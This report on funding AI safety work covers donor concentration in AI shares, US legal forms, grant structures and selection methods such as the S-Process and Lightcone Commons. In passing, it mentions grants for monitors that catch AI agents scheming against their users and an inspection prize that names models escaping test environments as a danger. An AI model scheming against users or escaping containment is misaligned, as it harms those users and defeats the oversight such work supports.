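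Grantees can't protect themselves just by having several funders, because a fall in AI shares would affect the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund, founders and employees together. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was also an early investor, although he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. If its revenue grew more slowly than it expected, it would still owe much of that money, and its shares could fall sharply. Most of the field's largest donors could then suffer a collapse like FTX's in the same month, even without fraud.

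The harm from reduced funding would depend partly on why the shares fell. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, companies would buy fewer chips and train fewer powerful models, so there would be less need for research on dangers from future systems. Tools against today's scams and abuse would still be needed, because criminals could keep using existing models.

The need for safety funding could grow at the same time as AI company shares fall. If a rival released a free model as good as Anthropic's best, Anthropic's profits would shrink, and many more people could use a powerful model without any company watching for misuse. A serious accident could also drive shares down just when the public most wanted an independent investigation. In either case, AI companies might cut their safety teams to save money, leaving more work for donors to fund.

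Some donors may see an advantage in keeping their shares. If AI becomes powerful faster than investors expect, the shares rise and the donor has more money when the danger is greatest. Investors call this mission hedging. It works only if the field can use the extra money quickly, and an evaluator can't hire and train a team in a month. A donor could sell enough shares now to cover several years of salaries and keep the rest to pay for computing, which an existing team can use almost at once.

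## Choosing a legal form and a type of funding

A donor with money for AI safety has to choose an organisation to hold it and a way to pay the people who do the work. In the United States, the legal form determines how soon the organisation must distribute the money, what outsiders can learn about it and whether it can pay for lobbying. The type of funding determines who bears the loss if a project goes badly.

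### Five legal forms

Private foundations, public charities and the charities that sponsor donor-advised funds all fall under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. A 501(c)(4) organisation is a nonprofit that promotes social welfare and can campaign for laws much more freely than a 501(c)(3) can. A donor can also give through a limited liability company (LLC), which is an ordinary private business. The deduction limits below apply to individuals and are given as a share of yearly income.

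| Form | Yearly payout | What the public can see | Lobbying | Company shares | Tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | 5 per cent of investments | Grants and major donors | Heavily taxed | Usually up to 20 per cent of votes, counting the donor's own | Listed shares up to 20 per cent of income, cash up to 30 |
| Public charity | None | Larger grants, but not donors | A limited amount | No general limit | Shares up to 30 per cent, cash up to 60 |
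| Donor-advised fund | None | The sponsor's grants, but not who recommended them | A limited amount, by the sponsor | Much the same as a foundation | Same as a public charity |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | None | Larger grants, but not donors | No limit if it serves the organisation's purpose | No general limit | None |
| LLC | None | Almost nothing | No limit | No limit | None until the company gives to a charity |

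Congress made tax deductions for donations slightly less generous from 2026. Donors can deduct only what they give above 0.5 per cent of their income, and they save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted.

Public charities have no payout duty because they already run programmes, whereas a foundation may only hold investments for one family (Brown, McGerty and Teodosio, 2026, *Understanding the 5% Payout Rule*). A foundation with $1 billion invested must distribute about $50 million, or 5 per cent, a year, and has until the end of the following year to do it (Frank Rimerman, *Private Foundation*). If it falls short, it owes a 30 per cent tax on the shortfall, and another 100 per cent if it hasn't caught up within 90 days of a warning (IRS, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*). The rule is easier to meet than it sounds, because a foundation can count a gift to a donor-advised fund towards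 its 5 per cent even if no working charity receives anything that year.

Foundations also pay a 1.39 per cent tax on their investment income, according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. A foundation selling $1 billion of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about $14 million, far less than the donor would have paid on the same sale.

The limit on company shares matters most to founders who still control their companies. Suppose a founder with 25 per cent of a $10 billion company gives two-fifths of that stake to a foundation, so that the foundation holds 10 per cent of the votes and the founder 15. Under the 20 per cent limit in the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, the foundation may keep only 5 per cent, so $500 million of its shares are excess. The first tax is 10 per cent of the excess, or $50 million, and the second is 200 per cent, or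 $1 billion, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*. The foundation normally has five years to sell a large gift of shares before these taxes apply, and it can ask for five more under the IRS's *IRC Section 4943(c)(7), Extension of period to dispose of certain assets*.

The combined limit rises to 35 per cent if outsiders control the company, and a foundation can generally keep up to 2 per cent regardless. An early employee of an AI company, who might own a fraction of 1 per cent, is unlikely to be affected by the rule.

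For AI safety donors, the most important difference between legal forms is how they treat lobbying, because many of these donors want new laws. According to the IRS, private foundations owe tax on any money they spend on lobbying or political campaigns. An exception in the IRS's *Taxable expenditures* lets them discuss a broad problem in public if they avoid the merits of a specific bill. A foundation could therefore publish a report on weak security at AI companies without owing the tax, but it would owe tax on the money it spent on an advertisement urging senators to pass a particular security bill.

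Public charities may do an "insubstantial" amount of lobbying, as the Civic Research Institute quotes the rule. A charity that wants a clearer rule can choose a fixed annual limit on lobbying spending, which is $300,000 if it spends $3 million a year on its mission. It then owes a 25 per cent tax on anything it spends above the limit, according to govinfo's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation*. Charities may not support a candidate for office under either rule.

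### Why a founder might choose a company

An LLC lets its owner fund a charity, a start-up and a lobbying campaign from the same account, while keeping the voting rights on shares held by the LLC. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015, and Anthropic's public benefit fund is also an LLC.

A donor who chooses an LLC over a private foundation gives up a tax deduction, but the deduction is worth little to someone whose wealth is mostly unsold shares. Suppose a founder with $10 billion in shares and a taxable income of $50 million a year gives $1 billion of listed shares to a private foundation. The founder can deduct up to $10 million that year and in each of the next five years, so only about $60 million of the $1 billion is ever deducted. If the company has not yet listed, the founder can usually deduct only what the shares originally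 cost. The founder also avoids tax on the rise in the shares' value, but an LLC can do the same by giving shares directly to a charity.

When a donor uses an LLC instead of a private foundation, the public loses the payout requirement, the published record of grants, and the legal guarantee that the money will go to charity, since the LLC's owner can take it back for personal use. In return, the government doesn't give up any tax revenue until the LLC gives money to a charity, unlike with a donor-advised fund.

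Some donors who use companies publish their grants anyway. Jaan Tallinn's grants can pass through SFC, the public-benefit corporation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. SFC's template letter to recipients describes the money as "non-investment" funding from Tallinn. The fund lists recipients and amounts on its website, which reveals more about him than a donor-advised fund would. However, a company's owner can stop publishing at any time.

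A donor who mainly wants new laws has good reasons to use a company or a 501(c)(4) organisation. A foundation's restrictions are much less of a problem for a donor who wants to pay for testing software or an incident database.

### General support and project grants

General support lets a charity spend a grant on any part of its charitable work. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2 million in general support for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum tied each of its December 2025 grants to a named project. Apollo Research's grant was for building monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users.

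Project grants make it easier to compare proposals and check what the money bought. They suit a tool with a clear specification, but they often leave accounting, computer security and the months between projects unfunded. They can also tie researchers to a plan that the next AI model makes obsolete.

The restriction may also be weaker than it looks. If a nonprofit was going to spend $500,000 of its own money on a monitor and a donor pays for it instead, the nonprofit can spend that money on something the donor never considered. A donor who dislikes half of an organisation's work can't avoid funding that half just by restricting the grant to the other.

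US law is another reason for foundations to prefer general support. A foundation owes no tax on a general support grant to a public charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

Many large grants fall between the two types. In September 2025 Coefficient recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI to expand its research team and add a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's records. The purpose is broad enough to cover most of what FAR.AI does. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several backers for that year, but this grant must account for most of the total.

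### Grants that grow in stages

Coefficient Giving made part of its largest grant for technical AI safety conditional. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution does theoretical and experimental research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and uses AI to speed up that research. It was about a month old when it announced the grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

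Coefficient is still taking most of the risk despite these conditions. They protect it from paying for researchers who never arrive or chips that nobody needs, but not from a research programme that fails, because the announcement mentions no condition about results. Two-thirds of the money is also unconditional, and that part alone equals 19 per cent of what Manifund's listed donors gave in 2025.

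Resolution started with a single funder but hopes to attract others once it has shown some success. It will pay well above nonprofit norms, which should help it meet a hiring condition but may make hiring harder for similar organisations. Its base budget includes a small amount for grants to outside researchers and shared services, so some of the money will still reach others in the field.

The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient approved another grant in 12 days, an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. A small first grant makes such speed less risky because the donor can reassess the project before giving more.

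Project Tailwind applies that idea to new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages:

| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Expanding a proven organisation, or starting one with an exceptional team |

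Founders don't need a legal entity for the first stage of Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. For the second, they need to have one, be ready to set one up, or use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money for them. They can apply for the next stage after as little as three months. The project also offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders, because Coefficient thinks talent is scarcer than ideas.

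Tailwind borrows its stages from venture capital, but they work less well without a market. A start-up's second round usually brings in new investors who look at its sales and set a price. At Tailwind, the organisation that picked the founders also judges whether they have done well, and the FAQ acknowledges that nonprofits have no growing revenue to guide them. Founders may learn to please Coefficient's staff, and the staff may be slow to admit a mistake. Requiring some money from another donor at the second stage would help, although in this field that donor may also rely on Moskovitz's money.

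### Prizes

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can verify the solution. By that standard, a prize is better suited to a device that limits what a data centre's chips can do than to a policy paper, whose quality is a matter of opinion. Delaney also suggests that recipients may be more willing to accept money from AI company employees if independent judges decide who gets it.

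The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which one AI company helps check another's security before the inspected company releases a model. The dangers include theft of a model and a model escaping its test environment. According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨亮, 2026), an independent, non-governmental auditor starts and leads the inspection and hires a rival company as a contractor to supply experts and computing. The inspected company has to consent.

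Tallinn will put in at least $5 million. He will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million, so the prize reaches $20 million only if others contribute $10 million.

A rival's engineers know where to look for weaknesses, so they would be useful inspectors, but companies won't want to let them in for the same reason. Even the full prize is worth far less than an AI company's secrets, so companies will probably take part only if they already want to. The prize might still pay an auditor to spend a year negotiating the terms. Judges can easily verify that an inspection took place, but two friendly companies could carry out a shallow one and still look safer as a result.

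According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund will also consider grants for prospective inspections. Such grants would help auditors that can't afford to work unpaid.

A prize can pay the average entrant very little. SafeBench, an earlier competition that the Center for AI Safety ran with money from Schmidt Sciences, awarded $250,000 to eight new tests of AI risk out of nearly 100 entries, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. That is about $2,500 per entry, much less than a serious test costs to build. The sponsor got the work cheaply because other people were already paying most entrants' salaries.

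### Investment and donated computing

A donor can also buy part of a company that makes safety tools. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing on an effective altruism website, describes an investor that puts $100,000 into each start-up in exchange for future shares. The terms cap the start-up's valuation at $10 million, so the fund gets a stake of roughly 1 per cent or more. If the company succeeds, the donor gets the money back and can fund something else. But customers may not want the product that would make AI safer, and an investor has a reason to side with the customers.

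Private foundations can count some investments with a charitable purpose towards their 5 per cent payout. Coefficient considers funding for-profit companies only if they are public-benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It by default gives away any shares it receives.

Donated computing is useful to researchers who already have salaries. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, to be used for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Like Nvidia's much larger commitment, the credits don't cover a researcher's living costs. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* avoids that problem by letting applicants request money, office space and computing in any combination, though it favours people who will work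 in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

### A nonprofit that may not be able to hire

Suppose a nonprofit needs $3 million a year for three years to employ 12 people at $250,000 each, including computing and overheads. A donor likes the plan but doubts the nonprofit can find 12 good people. If it finds only six, it will need $4.5 million over the three years instead of $9 million.

| Grant | Donor pays if it hires 12 | Donor pays if it hires 6 | Who carries most of the risk |
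|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million at once | $9 million | $9 million, twice what it needs | The donor |
| $3 million, renewed yearly | $9 million | About $4.5 million | The nonprofit |
| $5 million, plus $4 million if it hires | $9 million | $5 million | Both |

Paying $9 million at once makes hiring easiest, because the nonprofit can promise three years of work. If hiring fails, the nonprofit will have $4.5 million left over and be strongly tempted to lower its standards. The donor could require the nonprofit to return unspent money, but that would give it even more reason to spend.

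Yearly renewal protects the donor but can cause the failure the donor fears, because a good researcher may not leave a secure job for one with 12 months of funding. The nonprofit also depends on the donor staying rich and interested. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude and would have guessed higher. These are only guesses, but both renewals would fall within those two years.

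The conditional grant fits this doubt best. Its first $5 million would pay for six people for the full three years, with $500,000 left over, or for all 12 for 20 months. The donor should decide on the rest by about month 14 so that staff get enough notice.

Making the $4 million conditional on exactly 12 hires would be a mistake, because a nonprofit with 11 good researchers would lose the money unless it hired someone, qualified or not, for the last position. The donor could instead release about $667,000 for each hire after the sixth and have an outside researcher confirm that the new researchers are qualified.

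The donor should also hold the $4 million in cash. If it stays in AI shares and they fall by 80 per cent, only $800,000 would be left for the nonprofit, even if it met every condition. A private foundation may be able to count the reserved money towards its payout straight away, since the IRS allows foundations to set funds aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

If the donor mainly doubts the research idea, a hiring condition won't address that doubt, because a fully staffed team can still find nothing useful. A small first grant to test the idea would then be better than any of the three.

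## Choosing which projects to fund

In 2026 a newcomer with an idea for a safety tool could get a small grant from BlueDot Impact in about five days. A nonprofit that applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round waited five months, and the average grant was about $550,000. Fast funders read less and make smaller grants. Slower ones have time to debate a proposal before funding it, though they don't always use that time well.

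### Five methods compared

Most of the figures in this table come from Manifund. The last column is a judgement about what each method tends to get wrong.

| Method and example | Speed | Cost | Reach | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff seek out grantees (Coefficient Giving) | Six weeks for its largest technical safety grant | About 75 staff; 232 grants in 2025 | People the staff know or can find | Missing good strangers |
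| Open call (Astralis and Macroscopic) | Eight weeks promised | Unpaid time of everyone who applies | Anyone working on the chosen topic | Funding proposals that merely fit the wording |
| Regranting (Manifund's Falcon Fund) | About a week | One expert's time | Mostly the expert's contacts | Favouring people the expert knows |
| Small fast grants (BlueDot) | 5 to 12 days | About one full-time employee | Individuals and beginners | Paying for work that comes to little |
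| Reviewed open round (grantmaking.ai) | Weeks | Reviewers' time and 581 applications | Anyone who applies | Running out of money before good projects |

Staff who look for grantees can start from a gap that nobody has offered to fill. If they think the field needs a shared database of attacks on AI agents, they can find an engineer to build one and promise the money in advance. The essay *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* notes that permanent staff can also follow an organisation from year to year, keep sensitive grants private, and make money conditional on what the recipient does. But seeking out grantees takes a lot of work. One commenter on the essay, who does this in reproductive genetics, said each grant takes at least days and more often weeks or months.

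Foundation staff also share a reputation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to the essay that colleagues at a foundation tend to present a united front to the donor. The donor may never hear that half the team thought a grant was a mistake.

An open call reaches people the funder's staff have never met. Coefficient offered $40 million in 2025 for technical safety research in 21 areas. Listing areas shows researchers what the funder wants, but it also encourages them to use the funder's terms for whatever they were already doing.

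Applicants do much of the work in a call for proposals. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that funds one year of research and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together, they lose more research time than the fellowship funds. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. A long form would have been hard to justify for that sum. Astralis and Macroscopic used a short first form and promised a reply within four weeks, so applicants with little chance of funding lost less time.

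Regranting moves the decision to someone who may already know the applicant's work. The Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants work similarly on a larger scale. The grantors' combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million since the scheme began, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. A grantor who has worked with an engineer for years can judge that person far better than a stranger reading an application can, but may also overrate a friend, and nobody else has to approve the grant.

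BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, with an average of about $7,200. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of one full-time person works on them, which means about six grants every working day. Nobody can examine that many projects closely, but a bad $7,200 grant loses little money, and a good one may help somebody start a career. The average grant is too small to maintain a shared tool. BlueDot's seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 suit that better, and decisions on them take about four weeks.

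Grantmaking.ai, a platform housed at Manifund, tried to combine open applications with public expert review. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a site where applicants keep one profile for many funders and reviewers build a public record of their opinions. The platform's trial round distributed $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi to 33 of 581 applicants (5.7 per cent), an average of about $30,000 each.

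Reviewers endorsed 91 of the applications, so 58 projects with some expert support got nothing. Funding all 91 at the average size would have cost about $2.8 million. For a donor wondering whether the field can use more money, the endorsements are more useful than the success rate, although an endorsement doesn't prove that a project is good. Openness also didn't guarantee a wide range of judges. Manifund lists at least six grants that grantmaking.ai made on the recommendation of one reviewer, Gavin Leech.

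### How the S-Process works

The S-Process lets several people with different views direct a donor's money without giving any of them control of it. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Habryka, Kevin Arlin and Jason Moggridge developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation", because participants use software to see how different choices would change the grants.

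1. The donors agree on four to twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders.
2. Each evaluator draws a curve for an applicant that shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, since the first $100,000 may let a project exist and the tenth may add little.
3. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue in meetings and revise their curves.
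4. Each donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the donor values the next dollar that each evaluator directs.
5. The software gives each evaluator a budget from the donors' curves and turns the evaluators' own curves into grants.
6. The donors adjust the results if they wish and decide whether to pay.

An applicant can receive a large recommendation without broad support, because evaluators don't vote on applicants. In the 2025 round, one panel of three evaluators accounted for 97 per cent of the roughly $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None came from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everybody's. By contrast, the simulated evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the nonprofit FAR.AI, which suggests that many evaluators liked FAR.AI moderately. A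 committee that funded only what most members supported would probably have backed FAR.AI and turned the institute down.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 could also ask for a matching pledge, a promise to add to whatever they raised from others. The fund says the software raised the evaluations of applicants who asked for one, because a pledge could bring in outside money. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended that year.

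### A worked example

Suppose a donor has $3 million and two evaluators, A and B. The donor values the first dollar that A directs at 10 points and the first that B directs at 8. The value of the next dollar falls by 3 points for each $1 million that A directs and by 4 points for each $1 million that B directs. The donor should give A $2 million and B $1 million, because the next dollar is then worth 4 points with either evaluator.

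A and B choose between two organisations, X and Y, which have received x and y million dollars in total. A values the next dollar to X at 10 − 5x and the next dollar to Y at 6 − 2y. B thinks X is worthless and values the next dollar to Y at 8 − 4y.

If A spends first, it gives only to X until X has $800,000. At that point, the next dollar to X is worth 6 points to A, the same as the first dollar to Y. A then splits the rest so that the two values stay equal, giving X $1.14 million and Y $0.86 million in total. B adds its whole $1 million to Y, bringing Y to $1.86 million. A now has reason to regret its split, because another dollar would be worth 4.3 points at X and only 2.3 at Y.

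Now suppose they take turns giving small amounts, with A giving $2 for every $1 from B. Halfway through, A has given $1 million to X, B has given $500,000 to Y, and A values the next dollar to either project at 5 points. A then splits its second million between the two, while B continues to fund Y. X ends with $1.43 million and Y with $1.57 million, and A values another dollar equally at both.

The $286,000 difference is money that A would have given Y without accounting for B's contribution. When the funders take turns, A sees that Y's funding needs are being met and gives that money to X instead.

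B would have preferred A to go first, since B cares only about Y. If B had gone first, the result would have been the same as with turns. The website of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform for the S-Process, describes this as a general problem in charity, where every donor wants to go last so that they can pay for whatever nobody else will fund. Taking turns doesn't remove A's advantage in this example, but it saves A from having to delay.

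Published accounts of the real algorithm differ. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that participants take turns giving to whatever they value most. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives a more precise rule, in which people who want to fund the same organisation split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one wants to fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second person pays the remaining $50,000.

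Habryka's rule gives a third answer in the example. A wants X to have $1.25 million and Y to have at least $1.125 million, because at those levels A values the next dollar to either project at 3.75 points. A has two-thirds of the money, so it pays two-thirds of Y's first $1.125 million, or $750,000. B pays the other $375,000 and adds its remaining $625,000 alone.

| Rule | A gives X | A gives Y | B gives Y | X receives | Y receives |
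|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spends first | $1.14 million | $0.86 million | $1 million | $1.14 million | $1.86 million |
| Small turns | $1.43 million | $0.57 million | $1 million | $1.43 million | $1.57 million |
| Bill-splitting | $1.25 million | $0.75 million | $1 million | $1.25 million | $1.75 million |

The turn-taking figures therefore only approximate what Habryka's rule would produce. His rule makes A pay more towards a project that both evaluators like, which seems fairer to B, but it also gives A a reason to be dishonest. If A claimed to want only $857,000 for Y, X would get $1.43 million, as it does with turns. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat but thinks others would notice.

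### The 2026 round

In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of its estimated range. Separate panels evaluated applications in a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The estimates for each track come from the fund, and the results come from Manifund.

| Source of recommendations | Estimate | Recommended |
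|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six evaluators | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track, three evaluators | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track, three evaluators | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $10.40 million |

The Freedom Track's total was nearly eight times the top of its $2 million to $4 million estimate. The organisers had some warning, because in 2025 the track recommended $13.99 million against the same estimate. The donors settle each evaluator's budget only at the end, so a panel can exceed its estimate if the donors like its choices.

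Evaluators could recommend applications from any track, so the size of the Freedom Track doesn't show how much money went to projects about freedom. In 2025 only $1.11 million went to applications that targeted freedom alone. More importantly, three people directed about half of a $63 million round.

Evaluators had little time for sums of this size. The fund told them to expect 30 hours of work. If all twelve had worked exactly that long, each would have directed about $175,000 per hour. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time in 2026. That year's round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and Mowshowitz thought the process was "clearly breaking down" because there were so many.

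One of the Main Track evaluators was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The organisers had asked evaluators to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The critic read no application in full because they were so long, and thought that evaluators often relied on AI summaries. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, and that evaluator changed some of them after the critic objected. Such errors directly affect the size of grants. A commenter who may have been that evaluator said the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

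Staff at SFC, the company that runs the rounds, corrected parts of the post. They said that after skimming all the proposals, evaluators had to form opinions on only about 50, and that the worst software bug affected three proposals for less than a day. They also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless applications. Even the post's author guessed that the fund achieved over half of what a better system could with the same money. Mowshowitz called the specific criticisms valid but still thought well of the process overall.

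The most serious failure came after evaluators had made their recommendations. In September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said that SFC had not facilitated some of the applications they recommended. He also admitted that there had been confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. According to the critical post, the fund had also tried confusing eligibility rules meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy.

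A company can reasonably refuse to arrange a payment it thinks harmful, but applicants and evaluators needed to know the limits before they spent time writing and reading applications. After the announcement, on 3 October, the fund also withdrew a funding recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, although a Speculation Grant had already gone out.

### The advisory panel

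SFC formed an Advisory Organizations Panel in 2026 to give opinions on grants that might do harm as well as good. The S-Process needs such a check because one evaluator with a large budget can fund a project that most other evaluators consider dangerous.

The panel has nine invited members. SFC has named four of them: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. SFC asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, and members could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC says the panel cannot decide anything and has no formal role in the S-Process, though SFC had wrongly suggested in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants.

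Organisations working in the field know which projects could cause a public backlash or endanger others' work, but they may also compete with the applicants they review. FAR.AI ($919,000), the Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000) and the Center for AI Safety ($289,000) all received funding recommendations in the 2025 round. A negative opinion from one of them could reduce a rival's chance of getting a grant. Publishing all nine names would let applicants spot such conflicts, but some members might then be less frank.

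### Lightcone Commons

Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It keeps the curves and the split bills but changes much of the procedure around them.

| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Main rounds | One a year | Every three months at launch; now aiming for monthly |
| Application | Long form | Four required sections, which applicants can edit later |
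| Entry to the round | Usually needs a Speculation Grant | Open to all applicants |
| Evaluators' reading | Skim all, form opinions on about 50 | Whatever they choose |
| Evaluators' meetings | Required | Optional |
| Matching pledges | Special treatment | No special treatment |

Evaluators can now concentrate on their own fields, so an expert in computer security can rank 20 security projects and ignore the rest. The risk is that nobody closely examines an unusual proposal that fits no evaluator's speciality. To cope with more applications, Lightcone's staff give each one early ratings from one to five stars, along with the result of a program that detects AI-written text. A commenter asked how much these ratings would affect funding. They could affect it a great deal if busy evaluators open only highly rated applications.

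A project that can't wait for a round may get money from a "direct grantor", someone with a budget for immediate grants. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget normally stays $10,000 smaller. Grantors can act quickly, but this rule gives them a reason to predict what other evaluators will like.

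Donors pay an extra 3 per cent of their grants to the platform and 2 per cent to evaluators. On $45 million of grants, the full 2 per cent would give the evaluators $900,000, or an average of $60,000 each for the 15 who had confirmed by November. The actual sum is probably lower because large donors get a discount. Payment should make it easier to recruit good evaluators, but it also rewards those who tell donors what they want to hear. Habryka's defence is that evaluators with different views can criticise each other in front of the donors.

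Habryka estimates that donors need about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or about 50 to choose projects themselves. They can leave until they confirm their final grants. After that they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't. Tallinn made his $10 million for the first round conditional on $10 million from other donors, which protected him from paying for everyone else. Funders with a special interest can also recruit applicants for the shared round. For example, the Epistemics Fund, which Ought sponsors, also enters its applicants in the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

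No donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka may refuse to process a payment through Lightcone's own nonprofit or company, but the donor can still pay the recipient directly. This avoids the kind of dispute that SFC had in 2026, but it leaves participants with no shared way to stop a grant that most of them think is harmful.

The first round, at an expected $45 million, was much larger than Habryka had first predicted. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the grants are decided and posted a report on them. One recipient, Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, said the donors had decided to grant it $275,000. Recommendations had been due around 23 October, two months after applications closed. Habryka hopes to cut the average wait to two or three weeks in early 2027.

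### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund, which once supported Neuronpedia, used to be an obvious place for individuals and new projects to apply. It began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was still making 100 to 200 grants a year in 2024, worth about $5 million to $6 million. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million.

EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers said one reason was institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Such grants need more legal care than donations to established charities. They were also a large part of what made a small fund useful, since independent researchers and two-person start-ups have few other sources of funding.

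The fund had about $3.7 million left. Around $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round. That round was suitable because Lightcone can pay individuals and companies. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds led full-time by Lowe Lundin.

The new fund typically offers $10,000 to $150,000 and says it replies in six to eight weeks, though it warns on its application form that waits may be longer. None of its grants had appeared in the public database by 1 November. Several of the old managers plan to continue part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which currently supports only projects that it identifies itself.

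## ROOST, a shared set of online safety tools

ROOST is a nonprofit that gives platforms free software for catching and reviewing abuse. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with more than $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, Eric Schmidt and several foundations. Its two main tools began as other companies' software, and much of ROOST's work has been to make them usable by organisations with few engineers.

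### What small platforms lacked

In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' sites for spam and harassment. Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. The chat service Discord, a former customer, had to build its own replacement. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, said Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things but kept them private.

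Smaller companies could rarely afford to do what Discord did. Some tools were free, such as Meta's Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which finds copies of known harmful images. But a platform that finds such an image also needs somewhere for staff to review it, a record of their decision and a way to report it. Kyodo, a messaging company, had built its own review system, which could only group reports by user. Its backlog kept growing, and staff filed every child abuse report by hand, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026).

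### Why rivals paid together

The companies behind ROOST compete for users and engineers, but few people choose a chat app for its moderation software, so sharing it puts them at little disadvantage. Discord also argues in *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* that abusers who find an unprotected small platform later turn up on large ones. The companies didn't have to agree on what users may post, because ROOST supplies tools and lets each platform set its own rules.

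Politics probably helped too. BOOM's *Google, OpenAI, and Allies Team Up to Tackle CSAM Using AI Technology* points out that ROOST launched during a fight over child safety regulation in the United States, when companies were turning to self-regulation. A visible voluntary effort was useful to them, whatever their other motives.

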